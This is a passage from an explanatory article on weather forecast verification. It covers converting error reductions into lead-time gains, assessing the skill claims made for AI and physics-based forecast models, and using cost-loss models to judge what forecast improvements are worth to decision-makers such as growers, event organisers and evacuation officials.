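If the new error is a fraction c lower and errors at that range grow by a fraction g per day, the new system takes about c/g days to catch up with the old error:

hours gained ≈ 24 × c / g

Under Lorenz's growth law, g = a × (1 − E/E_sat), so the relative growth rate g falls as the error E approaches its saturation level E_sat. The table uses a = 0.4 per day, which makes small errors double every 1.7 days. The lead times assume a starting error of 10 m in 500 hPa height and a saturation level of 140 m. The anomaly correlation (AC) values assume a forecast with anomalies of realistic size.

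| Error as a share of saturation | Lead time | AC | Error growth per day | Lead time gained from a 5% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 days | 0.91 | 28% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 6.4 days | 0.75 | 20% | 6 hours |
| 70% | 8.5 days | 0.51 | 12% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 11.9 days | 0.19 | 4% | 25 hours |

The last column comes from the exact solution of the growth law. If r is the old error as a share of saturation and r′ = (1 − c) × r is the new one, then

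days gained = [ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(r′/(1 − r′))] / a

The short formula agrees with this to within half an hour in the first two rows. In the last row it gives 30 hours instead of 25, because the new forecast starts from a lower point on the curve, where errors still grow faster.

The same table can be used to convert hours into percentages. A system that is always six hours ahead has an error about 7% lower in the first row, 5% lower in the second, 3% lower in the third and 1% lower in the last. On a chart of percentages, its advantage would seem to shrink with lead time, although it remains six hours throughout.

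### Where the curve is nearly flat

A 5% cut in error gains 25 hours of lead time in the last row, six times as much as in the first, but the forecasts it extends are poor. A realistic single forecast is no better than climatology once its error reaches 71% of saturation, which happens here after about 8.6 days. At 90% of saturation, its error is 27% larger than climatology's, so most people would do better to ignore it.

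A climatology forecast has the same error at every lead time. After day 8.6 in this example, that error is smaller than the model's and never grows to match it, so by the horizontal measure climatology has an infinite gain in lead time over the model. A large gain in hours at long range can therefore simply mean that the new forecasts have become more like climatology.

Smoothing has a similar effect. The 25-hour figure applies only if both systems' errors level off at the same value. If the new system's error is 5% lower at every lead time, even after the errors level off, the gain at 90% of saturation is 42 hours. Once the old system's error passes 95% of saturation, the new system's error never reaches the same value.

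Surface forecasts reach this flat part of the curve within the usual medium range. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's single forecasts of temperature at 2 m with climatology on a coarse global grid. At day 10 the forecast had an RMSE of 2.42 °C and climatology 2.45 °C, a skill of 1%. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) likewise puts the limit for single forecasts of 2 m temperature and 10 m wind at about ten days, for two AI models as well as ECMWF's physics-based one. Forecasts of sea-level pressure still beat climatology at that range.

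Suppose a new model cut that day-10 temperature error by 5%, to 2.30 °C. Its skill would rise from 1% to 6%, and by the growth law it would gain about 10 hours of lead time. The model's developers could truthfully announce 5% less error, five times the skill or 10 more hours of lead time, but the error would still be only 0.15 °C smaller than that from forecasting the long-term average.

Ensemble forecasts are more useful at the same point on the curve. A reliable ensemble's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) levels off at the CRPS of climatology, so at 90% of that level the ensemble still has 10% skill relative to climatology. Hours gained there extend a weak forecast that can be better than none.

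### Five days of extra lead time for wind

Smith and colleagues published horizontal gaps for every 12 hours of a forecast, which makes the problem easy to see. They work mostly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service. Their AI model, Nested-EAGLE, has a fine 6 km grid over the contiguous United States and a coarser one elsewhere. They compared it with NOAA's physics-based global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), using 293 forecasts from February 2024 to January 2025 and checking them against observations. These are the gains over the contiguous United States:

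| GFS lead time | Extra lead time, 2 m temperature | Extra lead time, 10 m wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 78 hours | 78 hours |
| 3 days | 48 hours | 60 hours |
| 5 days | 30 hours | 48 hours |
| 8 days | 12 hours | 126 hours |
| 8.5 days | 6 hours | More than 156 hours |

Nested-EAGLE's lead over the GFS for temperature shrinks steadily and stops being statistically significant after about 7.5 days. For wind, the lead shrinks until day 5 and then more than doubles. The last entry has no upper limit because the forecasts end at day 15, when Nested-EAGLE's wind error was still lower than the GFS's error at day 8.5.

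The comparison with the GFS doesn't show that Nested-EAGLE's wind forecasts are useful 15 days ahead. Single forecasts of surface wind are close to climatology in accuracy by day 10, so the GFS error has nearly stopped growing by then. Nested-EAGLE was also trained to minimise squared error, which blurs its forecasts and probably makes their error level off at a lower value than the GFS error.

The large gains at day 1 have a different cause. Nested-EAGLE learned from a regional US analysis whose starting error was 48% smaller than the GFS's for near-surface temperature and 30% smaller for near-surface wind. Each advantage was worth 84 hours. That means Nested-EAGLE's errors grew by an average of about 19% a day for temperature and 10% for wind, so the smaller advantage in wind gained as much time.

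Errors measured at stations grow slowly at first because part of the error does not depend on lead time. Rasp and colleagues point out that wind observations are so noisy that the initial error is already large compared with its later growth. If the mismatch between a station and a grid box is 1.5 °C and the forecast's own error is 1 °C and growing by 28% a day, the measured error grows by only about 9% a day. A 5% cut in the measured error then converts to 14 hours of lead time, compared with 4 hours without the mismatch.

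Such a gain does not require better forecasts of the large-scale flow. Smith and colleagues found that Nested-EAGLE and the GFS had similar skill in forecasting 500 hPa height.

Where the error curve is flat, chance differences in error also convert to more hours of lead time. In a test with 84 forecasts, chance alone can change the error by about 1% at day 5 and 2% at day 10, which under the growth law correspond to one hour and six hours respectively. A six-hour gain at day 10 in such a test may therefore be due to chance.

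Individual forecasts vary even more. Chu et al. (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, used a model of error growth with random variations to calculate when each forecast's error first crosses a threshold. The crossing times had a long tail of late values and spread out more as the threshold rose. The lead time at which the average error crosses a threshold can differ from the average of the individual crossing times, so a centre needs to state which one it has calculated.

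### Testing published conversions

Rasp and colleagues equate WeatherNext 3's 5% improvement over its predecessor in upper-air forecasts with about six hours of lead time. Their conversion implies that errors grow by 20% a day, the rate in the second row of the first table. If forecasts gain a day of lead time per decade, six hours is two and a half years of progress. WeatherNext 3 came out only a little over a year after its predecessor.

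An older benchmark supports the 20%, at least for temperature. *WeatherBench* (2020) lists the global RMSE of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at days 3 and 5 on a coarse grid. The table adds the average growth rate between those days and the lead time that a 5% cut in RMSE would gain. The height errors are the benchmark's geopotential errors divided by the acceleration of gravity.

| Variable | Day 3 error | Day 5 error | Weekly climatology error | Error growth per day | Lead time gained from a 5% cut |
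|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height | 16 m | 34 m | 83 m | 39% | 3 hours |
| 850 hPa temperature | 1.36 °C | 2.03 °C | 3.50 °C | 20% | 6 hours |
| 2 m temperature | 1.35 °C | 1.77 °C | 3.19 °C | 14% | 9 hours |
| Rain | 2.36 mm | 2.59 mm | 2.32 mm | 5% | 26 hours |

WeatherNext 3's six-hour gain is therefore plausible as an average over many variables, though the gain could easily be three hours for one variable and nine for another. The rates are for RMSE, and the rates for an ensemble's CRPS will differ somewhat.

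A 5% cut in RMSE appears to gain rain forecasts a whole day of lead time, but by this measure they were already slightly worse than climatology at day 3. RMSE penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it fell. On a more lenient score, the curve would be steeper and the gain in hours smaller.

ECMWF's figures for its AI model, the AIFS, give a more believable estimate for rain. Haiden and Chevallier equate the AIFS's 10% advantage over the IFS with a gain of half a day to a day in lead time, which implies that the error grows by 10 to 20% a day. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of about one day for 24-hour rain totals and 12 to 24 hours for medium-range forecasts in general.

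The CRPS skill of ECMWF's ensemble for rain falls to only 10% at about seven days. A full day's gain would mean getting the same quality eight days ahead. The AI ensemble may not gain that much, because when ECMWF evaluated it against weather stations, it improved on the physics-based ensemble's rain scores only during the first half of the forecast.

The gain for wind depends on where and how ECMWF measures it. For wind at 100 m, the single AIFS forecast was about a day ahead of the IFS when checked against analyses. For wind at 10 m, the physics-based ensemble was more skilful than the AI ensemble when checked against stations, so the AI ensemble's gain in hours was negative.

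Haiden and colleagues found that the best AI models were ahead by a third of a day, or about 8 hours, in the upper air. This is less than the more general figure of 12 to 24 hours. If errors are 5 to 15% lower and grow by 20% a day, the formula gives a gain of 6 to 18 hours, which includes the first figure and overlaps with the second.

The gain in lead time also depends on which older system the new one is compared with. ECMWF reports that the second version of the single AIFS gained three days of skill over the first at 50 and 100 hPa, high in the atmosphere, and attributes this to adding variables at 10 hPa and other small changes. Three days would be thirty years of progress at the usual rate, but ECMWF compared the AIFS with its own earlier version, not with the best forecast available at those heights.

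NOAA's figures are harder to interpret. In December 2025 it introduced AIGEFS, an AI ensemble built on Google DeepMind's GraphCast. According to the announcement in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), early results showed AIGEFS "extending forecast skill by an additional 18 to 24 hours" compared with the physics-based ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* rounds this to a day. But later in the announcement, which Ocean News printed in full in *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA calls the two ensembles' skill "comparable". The developers, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), had used the same word two months earlier in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*.

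Both descriptions could be correct, depending on how fast errors grow. If they grow by 20% a day, a gain of 18 to 24 hours requires an error 15 to 20% lower, which is too large a difference to call comparable. If they grow by 4% a day, an error 3 to 4% lower is enough. Readers can't tell which case applies because the announcement doesn't name a score, a variable or a lead time for the gain. The evidence is better for NOAA's hybrid ensemble, which combines the AI and physics-based members. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed both the AI ensemble and the physics-based ensemble on several named scores, including the CRPS skill score and the AC.

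### Does a 40% cut equal a day per decade?

If forecasts gain a day of lead time per decade, they should have gained about four days since 1985. Haiden reports a 40% fall in day-5 errors, and dividing that by an error growth rate of 20% a day gives a gain of only two days.

The short formula fails here because the cut is too large. After a 40% cut, the error must grow by 67% to return to its old level (1/0.6 = 1.67), and its growth slows as it rises. Fitting the growth law to *WeatherBench*'s errors for temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up), with saturation at √2 times the weekly climatology error, gives a gain of 3.7 days. For this temperature, the 40% cut therefore agrees well with the gain of a day per decade.

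Despite this agreement, the same percentage improvement in temperature forecasts now gains less lead time. In the mid-1980s, cutting error by about 1.3% a year gained roughly 1.3 days per decade, because day-5 forecasts were closer to saturation and their errors grew slowly. The same rate now gains about 0.7 days per decade.

Haiden's slide also lists 500 hPa height beside the 40%, but the numbers don't fit there. Height errors grow about twice as fast, so the same calculation gives a gain of 1.7 days. A gain of four days would require cutting the error by about 60%. This is only a rough check, because the growth rates come from a coarse global grid and from models of one period. Still, a mismatch this large suggests that a single percentage can't describe both records.

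### Lead time when the forecast arrives

All the lead times above are nominal, so they include the hours that pass before users receive the forecast. According to Rasp and colleagues, centres typically produce a global analysis every six hours, include observations made up to three hours after its nominal time, and need about three more hours to compute and publish it. The newest available analysis is therefore between 6 and 12 hours old.

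WeatherNext 3 reduces the wait by starting a new forecast every hour. It updates the older analysis with satellite images, which are only about an hour old when they arrive. Suppose someone at 16:00 wants to know whether it will rain at 18:00. With a total delay of seven hours, the latest hourly forecast nominally starts at 09:00, so they get a nine-hour forecast. If the model started only every six hours, the latest run would be from 06:00 and they would get a 12-hour forecast.

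Rasp and colleagues measured the benefit of hourly starts by comparing WeatherNext 3 with the same model restricted to six-hourly starts. For rain, hourly starts gained two to three hours of lead time, close to the three hours they cut from the average delay. The improvement was clearest at short lead times because errors grow faster there. Under the conversion formula, three hours is worth 3.5% of the error when errors grow by 28% a day, but only 0.5% when they grow by 4%.

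Faster computing helps in the same way. NOAA's single AI forecast, AIGFS, finishes a 16-day run in about 40 minutes. Wang and colleagues describe it as four times faster than the GFS, a saving of up to two hours. Where errors grow by 20% a day, receiving a forecast two hours earlier is equivalent to reducing its error by about 1.7%, more than three times the effect of a typical contribution to an ECMWF upgrade. At that range, a six-hour delay would cancel the benefit of a model with 5% less error.

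### Reporting a gain at long range

A reader can judge a claimed improvement at day 10 only if the report includes several numbers together.

1. Name the score, variable, region and lead time.
2. Name the older system and the data used for checking. If the analyses favour one system or the stations measure mainly local detail, show both sets of results.
3. Give the skill that remains against climatology, before and after the change. For a single forecast, also check whether its anomalies have become weaker.
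4. Read the hours gained from the two full error curves, because the short formula is unreliable for large cuts and near saturation. If the new curve never reaches the old error, report that instead of a number. State whether the hours are nominal, and add any difference in delivery time.
5. Calculate the uncertainty of the percentage from paired forecasts, then convert both ends of its range into hours.

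For example, suppose a new ensemble's CRPS for 850 hPa temperature at day 10 is 2% lower than the old ensemble's, with a 95% range of 1 to 3%, and the old ensemble had a skill of 10%. Suppose also that the old ensemble's CRPS follows the growth law with a = 0.4 and levels off at the CRPS of climatology. The full result to report is then a rise in skill from 10% to 12% and a gain of 11 hours in nominal lead time, with a range of 6 to 16 hours.

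## When a better forecast changes a decision

A gain of 11 hours at day 10 is valuable only to people who act differently because of it. Suppose a fruit grower lights the orchard heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. If a new forecasting system gives a 60% chance on a night when the old one gave 40%, the grower lights the heaters either way, so the improvement doesn't help. The new system changes the decision only on nights when one forecast is above 5% and the other isn't.

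### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists usually study such choices with the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* dates to the early twentieth century. J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier set out a version in 1955, and Allan Murphy used the model in 1977 to compare yes-or-no forecasts with probability forecasts.

In the model, a user can pay a cost C to protect against an event such as frost. If the event happens and the user has not protected, they lose L. Protecting always costs C, while not protecting costs p × L on average, where p is the chance of the event. Protecting is therefore cheaper when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. The grower's 5% threshold would be right if heating cost 5 a night and the crop were worth 100.

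Someone without forecasts knows only how often the event happens in the long run, which is its base rate b. They can protect every day at a cost of C, or never protect and lose b × L a day on average, and the best they can do is choose the cheaper habit. With perfect forecasts they would protect only before events, at an average cost of b × C. A real yes-or-no forecast has a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F, so the average expense of following it is

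E = C × [H × b + F × (1 − b)] + L × (1 − H) × b

The first part is the cost of protecting after every warning, true or false, and the second is the loss from missed events. Relative economic value is the saving from the forecast as a fraction of the saving from perfect forecasts:

V = (E without forecasts − E) / (E without forecasts − E with perfect forecasts)

Dividing everything by L and writing α for C/L gives

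V = [min(α, b) − α × (H × b + F × (1 − b)) − (1 − H) × b] / [min(α, b) − α × b]

V is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that save nothing over always protecting or never protecting, whichever is cheaper. If V is negative, the user is better off ignoring the forecast. When a user's cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, the formula simplifies to V = H − F, which is the highest value the forecast has for any user.

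### What three extra hits are worth

Suppose frost occurs on 100 of 1,000 nights and destroys fruit worth 100 each time the grower has not protected it. A forecasting system warns of 60 of the frosts and issues false warnings on 45 of the 900 frost-free nights, so its hit rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 5%. An upgrade raises the hit rate to 63% without adding false alarms. The table gives the total expense over the 1,000 nights for growers with different heating costs.

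| Cost of protecting | Cheaper habit without forecasts | Old forecast | New forecast | Perfect forecast | V, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 (always protect) | 4,210 | 3,916 | 200 | Negative |
| 5 | 5,000 (always protect) | 4,525 | 4,240 | 500 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| 20 | 10,000 (never protect) | 6,100 | 5,860 | 2,000 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| 50 | 10,000 (never protect) | 9,250 | 9,100 | 5,000 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
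| 70 | 10,000 (never protect) | 11,350 | 11,260 | 7,000 | Negative |

Each extra hit saves a grower the value of the crop minus the cost of heating, so the three hits are worth 285 to the grower who pays 5 and 240 to the one who pays 20. These amounts are similar, but they add 60% to the 475 the first grower saved with the old forecast and only 6% to the 3,900 the second saved.

The growers who pay 2 and 70 gain nothing from the upgrade, because neither should follow the old forecast or the new one. The grower who pays 2 should light the heaters every night, since that costs far less than 37 missed frosts would. The grower who pays 70 would spend more on heating than the warnings save. The upgrade does slightly widen the range of ratios at which growers should follow the forecast, from between 0.045 and 0.57 to between 0.041 and 0.58.

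### Probabilities serve more users

A centre that issues yes-or-no forecasts has to choose one threshold for everybody. If it warns of frost only when the chance is above 50%, a grower with a ratio of 0.2 gets no warning on a night with a 30% chance, although heating costs 20 and the expected loss is 30. If the centre lowers its threshold to 20%, a grower with a ratio of 0.6 gets a warning on the same night and pays 60 to avoid an expected loss of 30. If the centre instead gives the probability, and that probability is reliable, both growers can choose correctly.

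Richardson compared ECMWF's single forecast with the ensemble for more than 1 mm of rain, five days ahead, in the winter of 2001–02. The single forecast gave users with a ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the saving from perfect forecasts, but it had no value for those below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble had more value at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared two AI systems and found the same pattern. One day ahead, a single forecast had value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and an ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. For unusually strong winds, neither system had any value from day 7 on.

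Users with low ratios also need more ensemble members. Someone who should act at a 1% chance cannot do so reliably with 50 members, because each member counts for 2%. In Richardson's idealised calculations, going from 10 to 50 members helped nearly all users, and further increases mainly helped those with low ratios. For an event that happens 1% of the time, these users could benefit from several hundred members. They also gained most when ECMWF made its ensemble's grid finer, in a test of temperature forecasts at a height of 1.5 km.

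At long lead times, forecast probabilities rarely move far from the base rate, so few users have a reason to change what they usually do. An idealised case shows how many decisions a small gain at day 10 could affect. Suppose the event is a temperature among the highest 10% for the date, and an ensemble's CRPS skill relative to climatology rises from 10% to 12%. If the ensemble is perfectly reliable and all distributions are normal, the results are as follows.

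| C/L | Habit without forecasts | Days on which the forecast changes it, old to new | V, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Always protect | 10% to 13% | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| 0.05 | Always protect | 32% to 36% | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| 0.1 | Either | – | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| 0.2 | Never protect | 11% to 13% | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Never protect | 0.16% to 0.35% | Below 0.01 |

Users with ratios near the base rate get about a third of the benefit of perfect forecasts, even though the ensemble's overall skill is 10%. The user with a ratio of 0.5 sees a forecast probability above 50% on about one day in 600 before the upgrade and one in 290 after it. Users with low ratios use the forecast mainly to find days when they can safely skip protection, and the upgrade gives them three or four more such days per hundred.

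### Scores as averages over users

The Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, has an exact meaning in the cost-loss model. Imagine a crowd of users who each stand to lose 1, with cost-loss ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the forecast probability is p, everyone with a ratio below p protects. Their costs run from 0 to p, so the average over the whole crowd is p²/2. The remaining share, 1 − p, take no action and lose 1 each if the event happens. The average expense is then

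- p²/2 if the event does not happen
- p²/2 + (1 − p), which equals (1 − p)²/2 + ½, if it does.

Over many days, the crowd's average expense is half the Brier score plus half the base rate. The base-rate term is what protection would cost even with perfect forecasts. The Brier skill score is therefore the crowd's saving as a fraction of the saving from perfect forecasts.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) interpreted the CRPS skill score as the value of a forecasting system to users across all cost-loss ratios and thresholds. They could do this because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, raising the skill score from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. They pointed out that the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height cannot be related to decisions in this way.

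The €10 billion depends on strong assumptions. There would have to be as many users with a ratio of 0.9 as with a ratio of 0.05, and all of them would have to have the same amount at stake. The step from 15 to 16 °C would have to matter to as many people as the step from 0 to 1 °C. In the few real cases that Richardson lists, the ratios are all low:

| Decision | C/L |
|---|---|
| Protecting drying raisins | 0.03 |
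| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Gritting winter roads | 0.125 |

A score that weights all ratios equally gives nearly 90% of its weight to ratios above the highest of these. For more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, the ensemble's Brier skill score at day 5 was only 0.06, but users with the most favourable ratios could get about 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. The Brier skill score therefore understated the forecasts' value to the kind of user Richardson found in practice. The ROC skill score for the same forecasts was 0.65, but most users would have got far less than 65% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

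### When scores rise and value falls

Doswell and Brooks explain in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* how forecasts can become more accurate by one measure but less valuable to some users. They credit Murphy and Ehrendorfer (1987) and Roebber and Bosart (1996) with showing how far accuracy and value can differ. A centre can raise its hit rate just by issuing more warnings, which hurts users for whom false alarms are expensive.

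In the frost example, suppose the centre issues more warnings than the old system did, raising the hit rate from 60% to 66% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The difference H − F, a common skill score, improves from 0.55 to 0.58. Total costs fall from 4,525 to 4,090 for the grower who pays 5 for heating, but rise from 9,250 to 10,300 for the grower who pays 50. The second grower would do better never to heat, which would cost 10,000. If the centre published probabilities, this grower could avoid the extra cost by heating only when the probability of frost was higher.

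Sometimes no forecast improvement can help. Doswell and Brooks give the example of hail, which can destroy a crop but usually comes with less than an hour's warning. A farmer can do little in that time, and whether to buy hail insurance depends on how often hail falls in the area, not on today's forecast.

*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tested whether better scores lead to better decisions. It compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI ensemble, using forecasts for 2021 and three decisions with made-up but plausible costs. In one, farmers chose whether to protect crops from frost. The two ensembles had similar CRPS values for temperature, but the AI ensemble was better at predicting what the farmers' choices would cost them when crops die only in severe cold. For more sensitive crops, its advantage shrank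 or reversed.

In another test, a wind farm had to promise how much power it would deliver the next day and buy expensive replacement power if it fell short. ECMWF's ensemble had the better CRPS for wind at that lead time, but the AI ensemble led to slightly lower costs. The differences were small, and the researchers checked each model against a different analysis, which may explain some of the differences. The frost result is still a useful warning, because changing the crop's critical temperature changed the ranking of the models.

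The usual scores are a poorer guide to how useful a forecast is for Indian farmers waiting to plant. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the date when the monsoon rains set in. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors in India's main monsoon region were about two days smaller than those from using the average historical date. At 16 to 30 days, most were about as good as the average date or worse. But most models still beat the average date at that range when the researchers defined the onset by large-scale winds instead of local rain. A forecasting centre that scored its models only on the winds would have overestimated how far ahead it could advise farmers on when to plant.

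### Partial protection, risk and trust

Protection is rarely complete, and heaters might save only half of the crop. Richardson shows that the model still works if C is divided by the loss that protection prevents. If heating costs 5 and saves 50 out of 100, the ratio is 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the grower should light the heaters only when the chance of frost is at least 10%. The formula for V stays the same with the new ratio.

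A second objection is that the model minimises average expense over many years, while a grower with a large loan could go bankrupt after one frost. Richardson answers this by replacing money with utility, a number for how good or bad each outcome is for that person. To find the threshold, one can ask the grower to choose between paying 20 for certain and taking some chance of losing 100. If the grower finds the two equally bad when the chance is 8%, the threshold is 8%, even though the cost-loss ratio is 0.2. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. Utility also helps when people cannot put a price on an outcome but know which outcome they prefer.

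Risk aversion can lead people to act sooner or to wait. A cautious grower lights the heaters, but a cautious Indian farmer delays planting, because seeds that sprout long before steady rain may die. Masiwal and colleagues suggest that farmers without savings might plant only when the forecast probability of onset is very high. These farmers need forecasts that can give high probabilities, which are rare at long lead times.

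Distrust is harder to include in the model, which counts a false alarm as one unnecessary payment of C and assumes the user will respond just as readily next time. Richardson notes that the value formula holds only if the consequences of each action do not change over time, and a user who stops listening after several false alarms violates that condition.

In the frost example, the upgrade raised the saving for the grower who pays 20 from 3,900 to 4,140. If that grower then ignored 6% of warnings at random, the saving would fall back to about 3,900. Users with low ratios are especially exposed to this problem because someone who correctly acts at a 5% chance will find that 19 in 20 alarms are false on nights with that forecast. Telling people the probability in advance lets them expect the false alarms, but the model cannot be used to predict whether this keeps their trust.

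### Act now or wait

The basic model assumes that people have only one chance to decide. In practice, they can often act early and cheaply on a poor forecast, or wait and pay more to act on a better one. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the model to two forecasts. In its example, the organiser of an outdoor event on Saturday can cancel on Thursday at a cost of C₂ or on Friday at a higher cost of C₁. Going ahead in bad weather leads to a still larger loss, L.

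On Friday the basic rule applies, and the organiser should cancel if the chance of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday the organiser has to think about what Friday's forecast might be. Let P be the chance that it will be bad enough to cancel, and let q be the chance of bad weather on Saturday if it is not. Waiting then costs, on average,

P × C₁ + (1 − P) × q × L

and the organiser should cancel on Thursday only if C₂ is lower than this.

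Suppose cancelling costs 20 on Thursday and 40 on Friday, the loss is 100, and Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of bad weather. Under the basic rule, the organiser would cancel on Thursday, because 30% is more than 20/100. The table shows how the decision depends on what the organiser could learn from Friday's forecast.

| Possible chance of bad weather in Friday's forecast | Cost of cancelling on Thursday | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
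|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (one chance in three) or 5% (two in three) | 20 | 16.7 | Wait |
| 50% (one chance in three) or 20% (two in three) | 20 | 26.7 | Cancel |

The chances average 30% in both rows, so Thursday's forecast is the same. Waiting is worthwhile in the first row because the organiser will probably have a clear answer by Friday.

The same example shows the value of an extra day of lead time. If Thursday's forecast became as informative as Friday's in the first row, the organiser could cancel for 20 instead of 40 when the chance was 80%, and go ahead when it was 5%. The average cost would fall from 16.7 to 10. The whole saving comes from cheaper cancellation, so the extra day would be worth nothing if cancelling cost 40 on both days.

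Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on artificial and real temperature forecasts. With artificial data, the rule was always at least as good as simpler strategies. With real forecasts, it was better overall, although the best of the simpler strategies beat it for some combinations of costs. Users can apply the rule only if they know how much forecasts tend to change from one day to the next. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2022) argues that forecast providers should consider publishing this information.

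Preparing for a hurricane involves a longer series of such choices. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) uses past storm tracks to estimate the chances of a storm moving from each position to the next. At each forecast update, the decision-maker can prepare, which is irreversible, or wait. Preparing becomes more expensive as time runs out, but later forecasts are more accurate. Such problems can be solved by working backwards. The last possible decision is an ordinary cost-loss choice. Its average cost becomes the cost of waiting at the update before it, and the same step is repeated back to the first update.

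Regnier and Harr compared this plan with one in which the decision-maker applies the basic rule again at every update, without considering that later forecasts will be better. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning ahead saved up to 8% with the same forecasts. Most of the upgrades described so far improve forecasts by much less than 8% (though savings and forecast errors are different quantities), so some users might gain more from a better plan than from a better model.

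False alarms in evacuations are expensive, but people can die if the order comes too late. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) argues that officials would decide better if they also had an estimate of the value of waiting. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) used US National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to calculate what happens when a community can prepare faster and so decide later. Officials typically decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, and in some regions each six hours cut from that time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A forecast that reached the same accuracy six hours earlier should have a similar effect.

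### Forecasts that keep changing

Forecasts have to change as new observations arrive, and the expected size of the changes can be calculated from the forecasts' errors. Jewson and colleagues show that if forecasts are well calibrated, the variance of the change between Thursday's and Friday's forecasts for the same day equals the variance of Thursday's errors minus that of Friday's. If the typical errors are 3 °C and 2.5 °C, the forecast should typically change by √(9 − 6.25), or about 1.7 °C.

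Changes in a forecast become a problem when they go back and forth. Suppose the forecasts for Saturday's temperature on four successive days are 14, 18, 13 and 16 °C, and the outcome is 15 °C. The total movement is 13 °C, although the first forecast was only 1 °C from the outcome. Haiden measures this jumpiness by comparing those two distances. Some reversals are unavoidable, because one day's observations can point to warmer weather and the next day's to colder. But if a rise is usually followed by a fall, the forecasts are reacting too strongly, and a user would do better to discount each change.

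Jumps between successive forecasts matter most when they cross a user's threshold for acting. An organiser who cancels after one forecast cannot restore the event after the next, and a road crew called out and sent home twice costs money both times. Jumps from 10% to 30% and from 70% to 90% are the same size, but only the first changes the decision of someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, who acts when the probability exceeds 20%. Repeated reversals also encourage people to wait longer than they should or to stop paying attention.

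AI forecasts tend to be steadier, changing less from one run to the next. For temperature 1.5 km up, ECMWF's AI model was roughly 20% steadier than its physics-based model, but only after day 3. Up to day 5, the AI forecasts were about as steady as the average of the physics-based ensemble. *AICON* (2026) reports a similar advantage for the German weather service's AI model over its physics-based model, ICON. In a check at weather stations in April 2026, successive AI forecasts were significantly more consistent for every surface variable, region and lead time tested. The paper suggests that forecasters and users may find steadier forecasts more trustworthy.

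The comparison with the ensemble average suggests that some of the AI models' steadiness comes from smoothing. An average hardly moves when a few members add or drop a storm, and a model trained to minimise squared error behaves similarly. A climatology forecast would be steadier still, because it never changes. For someone deciding whether to cancel, a steady forecast of light rain can be worse than one that changes from run to run but sometimes includes the storm. An ensemble avoids much of this trade-off. When a few members drop the storm, its probability might fall from 30% to 25%, while a single forecast would switch from storm to no storm.

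## What extra warning time has been worth

Extra lead time is worth most when it lets people do something they otherwise wouldn't have had time to do. People need minutes to reach a tornado shelter, two or three days to evacuate a stretch of coast, and weeks to change which crop they plant. Suppose a town needs 48 hours to evacuate, and its officials won't give the order until forecasts reach a certain accuracy. If forecasts used to be that accurate 44 hours ahead, a gain of six hours makes a full evacuation possible. If they used to be that accurate only 30 hours ahead, the same gain leaves the town 12 hours short.

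Most hazards call for several actions with different deadlines. Molina and Rudik (2024) point out in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* that a county can send generators to hospitals shortly before a hurricane but needs longer to build temporary levees. Few researchers have measured what better warnings did for the people who received them, and most of their studies covered lead times of three days or less.

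### Tornadoes

In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes with different warning times, including none, in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the warning time rose to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer warnings killed more people than those with none.

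Simmons and Sutter do not consider that last result robust because it depends on five deadly tornadoes. Only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anyone, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, so a handful of disasters can change the averages. The comparison may also be biased, because long-lived tornadoes tend to be violent, and one that stays on the ground for an hour gives forecasters plenty of time to warn the towns at the end of its path.

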